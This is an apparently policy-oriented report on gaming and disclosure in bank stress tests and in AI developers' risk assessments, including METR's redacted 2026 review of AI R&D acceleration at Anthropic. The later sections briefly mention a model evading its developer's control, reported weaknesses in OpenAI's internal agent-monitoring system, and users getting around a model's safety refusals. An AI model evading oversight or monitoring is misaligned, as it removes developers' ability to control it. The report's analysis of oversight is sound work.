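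National interests also affected the 2018 scenario. Some authorities argued for milder recessions in their own countries. Poland's economy shrank by only 0.2 percent in the scenario, and Polish banks lost the least capital. Some national authorities publicized their banks' small losses without mentioning that the scenario for their countries was mild.

The auditors praised the amount of data the EBA published, which was more than other authorities released. But the EBA left out each bank's capital requirement, after its board rejected a staff proposal to include it, so readers could see a bank's capital ratio after the simulated recession without knowing whether it was high enough. The auditors looked up the requirements for eight banks in the 2016 test and found that all eight would have fallen below them, a result the EBA had not mentioned.

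The EBA (2019) welcomed the report. It has since acted on some of the recommendations, but the basic design is the same.

| What the auditors recommended | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Add calculations by supervisors | Prescribed formulas now cover much of banks' income, but banks still model most loan losses |
| Choose banks by risk as well as size | The 2027 method still selects mainly by size, though supervisors can add banks |
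| Try different types of scenario | The main 2027 test still has one adverse scenario, with a separate climate exercise |
| Show results against capital requirements | The EBA reported in 2025 whether banks stayed above their requirements |

### Publishing the bank's figure and the supervisor's

In a January 2020 discussion paper on the future of the test, the EBA proposed a more radical change. Each bank would have two published results for the same scenario. The supervisor would be responsible for one and use it to set capital guidance. The bank would be responsible for the other and could calculate it with fewer caps and floors if it explained its assumptions.

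At present, a bank and its supervisor may argue over three submissions before the EBA publishes a single figure. Outsiders cannot tell whether the supervisor accepted the bank's first estimate or made it double its projected losses. Under the proposal, they might see that a bank expected its CET1 ratio to fall by two percentage points while its supervisor expected 3.5. If the bank expected a much smaller fall than its supervisor in every test, investors could ask why. The bank might be too optimistic, or the supervisor's model might leave out something about the bank's customers.

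The proposal would also have separated two aims that conflict in the current test. Supervisors want cautious figures for setting capital, but a bank that must follow cautious rules cannot show what it expects. With two figures, the supervisor could be as strict as it liked without suppressing the bank's own view.

But the bank would still want investors to see a good result, and would have fewer limits on its optimism. Supervisors would have to produce their own complete estimate for every bank, which would take more staff and better models. In a crisis, a large gap between the two figures might also make investors distrust both.

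The EBA did not adopt the proposal. The Covid pandemic began during the consultation, and the EBA postponed that year's test to 2021. Since then it has kept a single set of results for each bank and prescribed more of the calculation. This leaves banks less room to choose favorable assumptions, but investors still cannot see where a bank and its supervisor disagreed.

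## Whether banks adjust to a test they know

The arguments for and against disclosure both depend on predictions about how banks will behave. Researchers can look for gaming in banks' past behavior, but they have to separate it from real reductions in risk. A bank that sells its riskiest loans because the test projects heavy losses on them improves its result without gaming the test, since it has also become safer.

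### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The closest precedent for the Fed's new policy is a US stress test that failed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US home loans in mid-2008. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate them and directed it to set a capital requirement with a stress test. The law also required OFHEO to publish enough detail for anyone with the right data to run the test. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the supervisory model "can't be a black box", and the agency published every scenario, equation and coefficient in the Federal Register.

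The test took effect in 2002. That year, three economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, wrote in a paper published by Fannie Mae that the companies' risk of insolvency would be "effectively zero" if they met the standard. Both companies reported more than enough capital to meet it in all 24 quarters the rule was in force. On 6 September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

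Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about 75 percent of the companies' business. They used a commercial database of individual loans to compare three versions of the supervisory model:

- OFHEO's original equations, with coefficients estimated from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997. OFHEO never re-estimated them.
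- The same equations, re-estimated every quarter from the latest seven years of data.
- The re-estimated equations with extra information: borrowers' credit scores, whether they had documented their income and assets, and unemployment and house prices in their county.

The researchers first ran each version of the equations with the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, to judge the equations separately from the scenario. OFHEO's original equations still predicted that only about 0.5 percent of the mortgages would default over two years. The actual figure was about 2.0 percent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 percent in 2008. Re-estimating the equations cut the error roughly in half during the housing bust.

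One reason is that small down payments had become much riskier. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90 percent of their home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely, according to the re-estimated equations, but OFHEO was still using the old relationship.

The researchers then ran OFHEO's ten-year stress scenario through all three versions. The law already required the companies to hold capital equal to at least 45 basis points of the mortgages they guaranteed, so a projected loss below that level would not have shown that they needed more.

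| Version of the supervisory model | Projected loss when the government took control | First projected loss above 45 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 51 basis points | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 170 basis points | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with extra information | About 370 basis points | Near the end of 2007 |

OFHEO's original equations gave their first warning in the same quarter that the companies collapsed.

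The scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices fell 11 percent from peak to trough, compared with almost 18 percent in the real crisis. They rose slightly for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages become increasingly likely to default. With the real fall in prices, the best version of the model would have projected a loss of 67 basis points in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the collapse.

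An earlier warning would have been difficult even with better equations, because the test ignored mortgages the companies might buy later. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them.

### Whether publication caused the failure

Barr uses this case as a warning against publishing supervisory models. Frame and colleagues mainly blame outdated equations and a mild scenario, which a secret test can also have. But they also think publication is one reason the equations went out of date, because OFHEO would have found it cumbersome to change a model written in full into a regulation. They add that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise. It gave the companies less reason to invest in their own risk management and would have let them take risks that the equations missed.

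Politics made changes even harder. OFHEO needed Congress to approve its budget every year, and the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. A regulator in that position might have hesitated to raise the companies' requirements even if its model had been secret.

The study provides little evidence that gaming caused the failure. The original equations left out credit scores and missing documents, so the companies could have gamed the test by buying loans from borrowers with poor credit or unverified incomes. They did accept somewhat weaker borrowers, as the 10th-percentile credit score on new loans fell from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007. But adding credit scores and documentation to the equations barely improved the forecasts. Most of the improvement from the extra information came from local unemployment and house prices, which the companies did not control.

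Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had little to gain from a better result. Freddie Mac's stress test requirement stayed below 2 percent of its assets from 2003 to 2007, while its ordinary minimum was between 3.0 and 4.5 percent, so lowering the stress test requirement would not have saved it any capital. A large US bank can save billions of dollars by improving its result, so the absence of obvious gaming at the two companies is weak evidence about what banks will do. The study also covers only one type of mortgage and could have missed gaming with others.

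The case is more informative about updating models. Re-estimating the equations would have more than tripled OFHEO's projected loss by the time of the collapse. The Fed can probably still re-estimate its equations without asking for public comment, but adding new information, such as credit scores, could take it much longer.

### Looking safer on the test date

The clearest evidence of window dressing comes from the ECB's review of bank assets in 2014, before it took over supervision of large euro area banks. In *Stressed Banks?*, Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues (2023) used official registers of securities and loans to follow what banks did before and after the review. After the ECB announced the review, the banks covered by it reduced their riskier securities and their lending, cutting the riskiest securities most. Investors outside the banking system bought what the banks sold. Once the review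 was over, the banks bought risky securities again but did not go back to riskier lending.

The securities trades were window dressing, because the banks reversed them as soon as the supervisors' review ended. An earlier version of the study found that the review explained the changes, rather than the usual tidying of accounts at the end of the year. The cut in lending was a lasting reduction in the banks' risk, but it hurt the risky firms that lost credit, including some that had been highly productive. The banks probably reversed only the securities trades because it is much easier to sell a bond and buy a similar one a few months later than to do the same with a loan to a local company.

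Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj (2025), in *Gaming the Test?*, found a similar pattern before the EU-wide tests of 2021 and 2023. They compared the tested banks with similar banks outside the test, using the calculation

*effect of the test = change at tested banks − change at comparable untested banks*

In the last quarter before the tests, tested banks raised their CET1 ratios by an estimated 20 basis points more, on average, than untested banks. The banks that later scored in the bottom 25% raised their ratios by about two percentage points, starting two quarters before the tests. Banks with the best results made no significant change. The increases faded once the tests were under way.

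Banks raised their ratios mostly by reducing risk-weighted assets, not by adding capital. The weakest banks cut these assets by about 5 percent. At a bank with a ratio of 18 percent, close to the sample average, that cut would add only about one percentage point, so it does not fully explain the estimated two-point rise. The comparison group is also imperfect, because the typical tested bank was about 20 times as large as the typical untested one, even after the researchers matched the banks as closely as they could. They adjusted for size and several other differences, but such adjustments are less reliable when the groups differ so much.

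Window dressing is still the most likely explanation, because the increases were temporary and were largest at the banks with the most to gain. Those banks still received the worst results, so it had limited success. They may have expected poor results, because 40 to 50 percent of the banks in the bottom quarter of one test were also in the bottom quarter of the next.

Secrecy would do little to stop this kind of gaming. The European banks acted before the EBA had published its scenario, and they needed to know only the test date and roughly what the test would measure. *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) found signs that US banks managed their capital ratios around the Fed's tests when most of the Fed's equations were secret. An unpredictable test date would address the gaming more directly, but the Fed uses one only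 for the global market shock.

### Changing the model and keeping the loans

European banks calculate their own losses, so they can improve their results without selling anything. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018; journal version 2024), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, looked for this between the EU tests of 2014 and 2016. The EBA publishes its scenarios and each bank's projected loss rates by country and type of loan. The researchers could therefore estimate how strongly each bank's losses responded to the scenario in 2014, and then what the same models would have projected in 2016. This let them divide the change into three parts:

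*change in projected loss = effect of the new scenario + effect of the new portfolio + effect of model changes*

Suppose a bank projected a loss of 2 percent in 2014. Its loans have not changed, but its old model would project 3 percent under the new scenario. If the bank instead reports 2.2 percent, changes to its model have lowered the projected loss by 0.8 percentage points.

Niepmann and Stebunovs found that model changes reduced losses most at the banks where the new scenario would have increased them most. The changes were also larger at banks that relied more on their own models to set risk weights. In their VoxEU summary, *How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA stress tests*, they concluded that some banks had made the test significantly less stringent by "manipulating the results".

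Gaming explains this pattern well. Banks also improve their models for honest reasons, but those improvements should raise projected losses about as often as they lower them, and should not be concentrated at banks facing a harsher scenario. Errors in the estimates could account for part of the pattern. If researchers overestimate how much a new scenario would hurt a bank, they will also overestimate the model changes that seem to offset it.

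Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara had earlier used a similar method to study the 2011 and 2014 tests and concluded that the results were informative and unbiased, as Niepmann and Stebunovs acknowledge. Both findings could be right, because they cover different tests. An article published by the ECB (2019) argues that the EU-wide test may be prone to gaming.

Supervisors can counter this by challenging the banks' figures. Kok, Müller and colleagues found in *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (2021; journal version 2023) that scrutiny during the test led banks to reduce their risk, apart from any effect of capital requirements. This is evidence of real risk reduction in a test whose method was public. It supports Quarles's view that examiners can limit the damage from disclosure, and Barr's view that a stress test can be useful without a formula that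 turns results into capital requirements. But the effect seems to have been strongest at banks that already managed their risks well, so scrutiny may have the least effect on banks with poor risk management.

### Portfolios that grew alike

In *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks*, Bräuning and Fillat (2019) used detailed data on business and commercial property loans since 2011. They found that stress tests made large US banks more alike, because banks with poor results tended to make their portfolios more like those of banks with good results. This does not by itself show that the banks gamed the test.

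A bank that copies a more successful one may be learning which loans hold up in a recession, or only which loans have low projected losses in the Fed's equations. The data cannot separate these motives, because the years after 2011 included no severe recession to show which loans were really safe. *How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending* (2021), by the same researchers, notes that diversified, well-capitalized banks are generally safer individually, even if their shared exposures may make the whole system riskier. It also finds that companies that borrowed from banks with worse test results invested less.

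European banks seem to have moved slightly in the opposite direction. Barbieri and colleagues measured how similarly two banks divide their assets with the formula

*similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / [√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …)]*

where *a₁* is the share of the first bank's assets in one category, *b₁* is the second bank's share in the same category, and so on. The score is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the banks have no categories in common. Suppose one bank divides its assets equally between mortgages and business loans, while another has 80 percent in mortgages and 20 percent in business loans. Their score is 0.86. If the second bank changes its shares to 60 and 40 percent, the score rises to 0.98.

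Compared with untested banks, tested European banks became about 1 percent less similar to one another just before the tests, and about 2 percent less similar during and after them. Banks with poor results changed the most, and they reduced their risk in different ways. This may be because European banks use their own models, so they have no shared set of equations to adjust their loans to. If so, it would support the fear that publishing the Fed's equations will encourage model monoculture. But the US and European studies cover different years and different parts of banks' portfolios, so the design of the tests may not explain why their findings differ.

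### Predicting a test whose equations are secret

US banks could predict a lot about their results long before the Fed published its equations. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the Fed's projected losses for 18 banks in 2012, 2013 and 2014. Across banks and loan types, the correlation between projected losses was 0.96 for 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 for 2013 and 2014, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

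These figures exaggerate what a bank could learn from its previous result. JPMorgan Chase has far more loans than a regional bank, so its dollar losses will be larger every year. Loss rates remove most of this effect, but their correlation across banks and loan types was still high, at 0.90 between 2013 and 2014, excluding one extreme figure for Goldman Sachs.

The Fed's two stress scenarios also produced surprisingly similar patterns of losses. In 2014, each scenario had 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have hurt very different kinds of loans. But Bank of America's projected losses were a little over 25 percent higher in the severe scenario than in the milder one for each of the seven types of loan. Glasserman and Tangirala recommended more varied scenarios to make the test more informative.

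They offered several innocent explanations for the predictability. Banks' portfolios change slowly, the Fed's scenarios were fairly consistent, and its supervisory models had become more settled. But they also pointed out that banks have reasons to avoid assets that carry high capital requirements and to align their own risk estimates with the Fed's. Predictable results are therefore compatible with gaming but do not show that it happened.

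A bank also can't learn everything it would need to game the test from a predictable total. In 2014, the average projected loss was 15.6 percent on credit cards and 4.6 percent on first mortgages, so any bank could see that card loans would lose more in the test. But it would have needed the full equations to see which card loans the Fed treated too leniently.

Predictable losses are also consistent with banks' complaints about volatile requirements, because capital depends on revenue too. The correlation between banks' projected pretax income as a share of assets in 2013 and 2014 was only 0.72, although Ally alone accounted for most of the difference. Even a modest surprise in income can change a bank's capital buffer substantially.

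### The June 2026 results

None of these studies compares what banks did before and after a regulator published its equations. Researchers could first make this comparison for the Fed with the 2026 US test, because banks had seen the equations and a draft scenario in October 2025, before the balance sheet date. Campbell reported that the banks' combined capital fell by less in that test than in any other since the 2020 reform.

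Gaming could produce a result like this, but so could a milder scenario, higher revenue, more lenient equations or safer loans. The Fed had also changed some of its equations and tested ten more banks than in 2025. Changes to the equations alone can affect results enough to hide any gaming. Barr expected three proposed revisions to add 100 basis points to capital ratios, five times the average effect that Barbieri and colleagues found before the European tests.

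The buffer freeze also gave banks less reason than usual to game the test, although some may have adjusted their balance sheets in December, before the Fed voted for the freeze. Banks had ten weeks after seeing the draft scenario, which was enough time to sell securities but not to rebuild a loan portfolio. Finding no gaming in the 2026 results would therefore not show what banks would do if they had more time and more capital at stake.

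The Fed could measure the effect of portfolio changes by running the published equations and a single scenario on the balance sheets from both years:

*portfolio effect = projected loss on the new portfolio − projected loss on the old portfolio*

Suppose a bank's projected loss was $10 billion in 2025 and $8 billion in 2026. If the 2026 equations and scenario give a loss of $8.5 billion on the bank's 2025 portfolio, changes in the portfolio account for $0.5 billion of the drop, and the new equations and scenario account for the other $1.5 billion.

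The Fed would still have to find out whether the bank's real risk had fallen by as much as its projected loss. Loan interest rates could help, since banks usually charge riskier borrowers more. If a bank switched to loans with lower projected losses but higher interest rates, the equations may understate the new loans' risk. Actual defaults would be better evidence, but there might not be many until a recession.

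If banks are gaming the equations, they should also have expanded most in the types of loan for which the published equations projected smaller losses than the banks had expected. Researchers could look for this by comparing the equations' projections with banks' own loss estimates from before October 2025. A general improvement in lending standards would not produce the same pattern.

One way to detect window dressing is to study the smaller banks that the Fed generally tests only every other year. If these banks reduced their risk shortly before the balance sheet date in test years but not in other years, the test would be the likely cause. The monthly and quarterly FR Y-14 filings would show whether the banks reversed the changes afterwards.

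Those filings are confidential, so this work would fall mainly to economists inside the Federal Reserve System, such as Bräuning and Fillat at the Boston Fed. They will have a better test to study once the Fed calculates new buffers in 2027, because banks will then know the equations and could free up capital by using them.

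## What AI developers must publish about their risk assessments and what they may withhold

Economists at the Fed can look for signs that banks are gaming the stress tests because banks must give the Fed confidential data about their loans. AI developers hold most of the evidence about their systems. Before 2026, no US law required them to publish their risk assessments, although several did so voluntarily. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act.

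### California

SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might give expert help with a biological weapon or evade its developer's control.

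Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits these risks. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier AI model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in a system card, the report they commonly release with a model. The law does not prescribe any tests or specify how detailed a summary must be.

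Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI models. A company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Officials may pass these reports to lawmakers and other agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The California Legislature justified this reporting in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) as a way for the government to respond if dangerous abilities emerge.

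ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer may also redact them to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the original text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the reason was genuine.

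The duty to explain is easy to avoid, however, because it applies only to redactions. Suppose a developer runs ten tests of whether its AI model can help make a biological weapon, and two give worrying results. The developer must explain itself if it describes all ten tests and blacks out those two, but not if it writes only a general summary, because then it has redacted nothing. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but someone would have to know about the two tests to notice that the summary was misleading.

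### New York and the federal challenge

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, although she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The legislature agreed to amend it, and Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They align the act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will publish much the same documents as in California and can redact them on the same grounds.

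New York gives developers 72 hours to report most safety incidents, while California gives them 15 days. New York also puts its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, in charge of enforcement and lets it write further rules. The department may be able to use this power to decide how much a summary must contain.

The federal government could still try to block both laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order does not cancel any state law, because only Congress or the courts can do that.

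### The European Union

The safety and security chapter of the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is for developers of models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

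Signatories must give the EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, a full report on each AI model by the time they release it in the EU, with a short extension in some cases. The report explains how the developer ran and scored its tests, how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Developers may redact this version only if national security law requires it.

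The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries describe test results at a high level, and developers can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code does not require them to explain what they removed.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
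|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A framework, plus summaries of assessments and results for each new AI model | Much the same as in California | Summaries of the framework and report, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| What only the authority gets | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The full framework and report, plus incident reports |
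| Grounds for redacting public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same as in California | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer explain a redaction? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Yes, as in California | No |
| In effect | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

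Californians have a firmer right than Europeans to see a summary of a developer's risk assessment, but the EU's AI Office sees far more of the evidence than California's officials do.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, gave an outside evaluator unusually deep access to its internal data and then redacted much of what the evaluator wrote. The evaluator, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called METR, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI models help to build their successors, those successors could become much more capable before anyone knows how to control them.

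Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this danger. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this kind of access as a substitute for publication. The company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions.

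METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased AI models but did not ask to use them. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its AI models for the work.

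METR's main estimate, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Across that range, a year of work now brings as much progress as between about 16 months and three years did before.

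METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to keep rival developers from using its confidential information to move faster.

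METR could still publish its broad conclusions. It also had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

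Readers can follow the part of the argument that rests on test scores. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included AI models from all developers, it got 1.4.

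Readers therefore can't tell from the published scores whether the pace of progress has doubled or barely changed. METR had secret evidence to help it decide, so readers have to trust its judgment. They are in a similar position with the 80 percent figure, because some of the evidence about competing explanations is also secret.

The bottlenecks matter most for predicting what happens next. If AI speeds up programming but researchers still have to wait weeks for each large training run, the acceleration may soon level off. In a commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the absence of observed bottlenecks among METR's central conclusions. He regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, but thought the redactions worth accepting if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the report.

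Anthropic also limited what METR could find out. It had planned to let METR check how the company divided its computing power between making AI models more capable and making them safe, but it dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A rule on redactions would not cover that decision, because METR had no finding to redact.

Readers who cannot see the evidence have to judge the evaluator instead, and METR disclosed two facts that bear on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

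Anthropic had removed nothing from a different METR review two weeks earlier, even though it had the right to veto the whole review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and the reviewers had much less access. An evaluator who sees little may have little that a company wants to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness.

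METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. This statement is more useful than the explanation of a redaction under SB 53, which comes from the company that made the redaction.

### The public and private versions of the August report

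While it had this access, METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its AI models, including the risk from automating its own research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. The private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to research running 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

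The public wording accurately described the central estimate. But Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two, so a reader would want to know how close the estimate was to that threshold and how far off it could be. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's AI models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

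Developers can also leave evidence out of a report instead of redacting it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 report, found no specific redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey whose results it only summarized. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the details out.

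Even the redacted assessment gave outsiders enough information to challenge Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded from the public text on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. Anthropic was preparing for a public share sale and had told investors that week that it might "imminently" reach the threshold. On 10 November it amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future AI models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

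### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December on the grounds that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and said Anthropic was still weighing the trade-off (White, 2026).

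Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason to withhold information from the public need not be a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had said it was worried about competitors, who would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless someone leaked it. The risk of a leak grows with each new reader, but a company could reduce it by letting only a few people read the report in a secure room.

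Mowshowitz has backed a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Congress could then see the evidence even if the company never agreed to publish it.

### The reasons for withholding

Developers have several reasons for keeping parts of an assessment secret, and each one justifies withholding different material.

Misuse is the most obvious danger of publishing tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It is a strong reason to withhold the questions and answers but a weak reason to withhold the scores. A test might ask an AI model to find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure for growing a virus. Publishing such questions with correct answers would give readers advice on growing viruses. The overall score would help an attacker much less, though it may suggest which AI model to try.

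A developer may also need to keep a security weakness secret until it has fixed it. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but that METR had not verified this. A company that can fix a problem has a reason to delay publishing it, but not to withhold it permanently.

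Trade secrets can stay sensitive for a long time. If a developer revealed how much computing power it used at each stage of training, a rival could copy the approach without paying for the failed experiments that led to it. Such details can be essential to assessing how fast AI is improving, but they matter much less when testing whether a model can help make a weapon. A developer would therefore need a better reason than trade secrets to withhold the score from a weapons test.

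**Speeding up competitors.** Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report was partly commercial and partly about safety. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions because the details had commercial value and could help rivals speed up their research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly has a good reason to withhold details that would help other developers advance it faster.

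But a company that cared only about profit would make the same redactions. Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Outsiders can't tell from the redacted report which motive is stronger, but the company's willingness to show the evidence to non-competitors gives some indication. Anthropic showed it to METR but had so far declined to show it to Parliament.

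Finally, publishing a test can spoil it for later AI models. None of the three sets of rules lists this as a separate ground for redaction, but in practice developers do not need one because they can summarize a test's results without including its questions.

### The case for fuller reporting

A published score may mean very little without details of the test. Suppose a developer reports that its AI model answered 60 of 100 difficult biology questions correctly. That is worrying if human experts average 40 but fairly reassuring if they average 90. And if the model's safeguards made it refuse 30 of the questions, it got 60 of the remaining 70 right, or 86 percent. Someone who got around the safeguards might have a much more capable assistant than a reader would expect from the published score.

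The number of questions matters too. If the questions are a random sample of those the developer could have asked, the margin of error is roughly

*1.96 × √[score × (1 − score) / number of questions]*

If an AI model scores 60 percent on 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so its true ability could plausibly be between 50 and 70 percent. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 3 points. A reader who knows only the score cannot tell whether a five-point gain over the previous model is a real improvement or chance.

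McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for such details in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers tests of chemical and biological abilities, and includes a three-page template for developers. STREAM asks them to report:

- what ability the test measures and how that ability could contribute to harm;
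- how many questions there are, what form they take and how the developer graded the answers;
- which version of the AI model took the test, with which safeguards, and how hard testers tried to get its best performance;
- the scores, their uncertainty and how people performed on the same test;
- how the results affected the developer's conclusion about risk, and what results would have changed it.

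The last item makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result. A developer that states in advance that a score above the expert average would count as evidence of danger cannot later dismiss such a score without readers noticing.

Developers can report most of this without helping attackers or competitors. STREAM asks for a sample question, but a developer can choose a harmless one. Nobody can learn how to make a weapon or train an AI model from the number of questions or the experts' average score. SB 53 would allow a developer to publish all these details but requires only summaries. The EU code requires many of these details in the full report, which goes to the AI Office, not the public.

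A developer that reports which laboratory tasks its AI model performs better than experts also tells attackers where the model would be most useful to them. It could instead give regulators the results for each task and publish only the average, but readers then couldn't tell whether the model was moderately good at every task or excellent at the most dangerous one.

STREAM would not have solved METR's problem either. It covers tests with questions and scores, while much of METR's evidence was forecasts, interviews and internal measures of research progress. A developer can also fill in the whole template with mistaken or selectively chosen figures. Readers could judge whether the test was well designed, but someone with access to the original data would still have to check the results.

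## What happens when an AI test is known in advance

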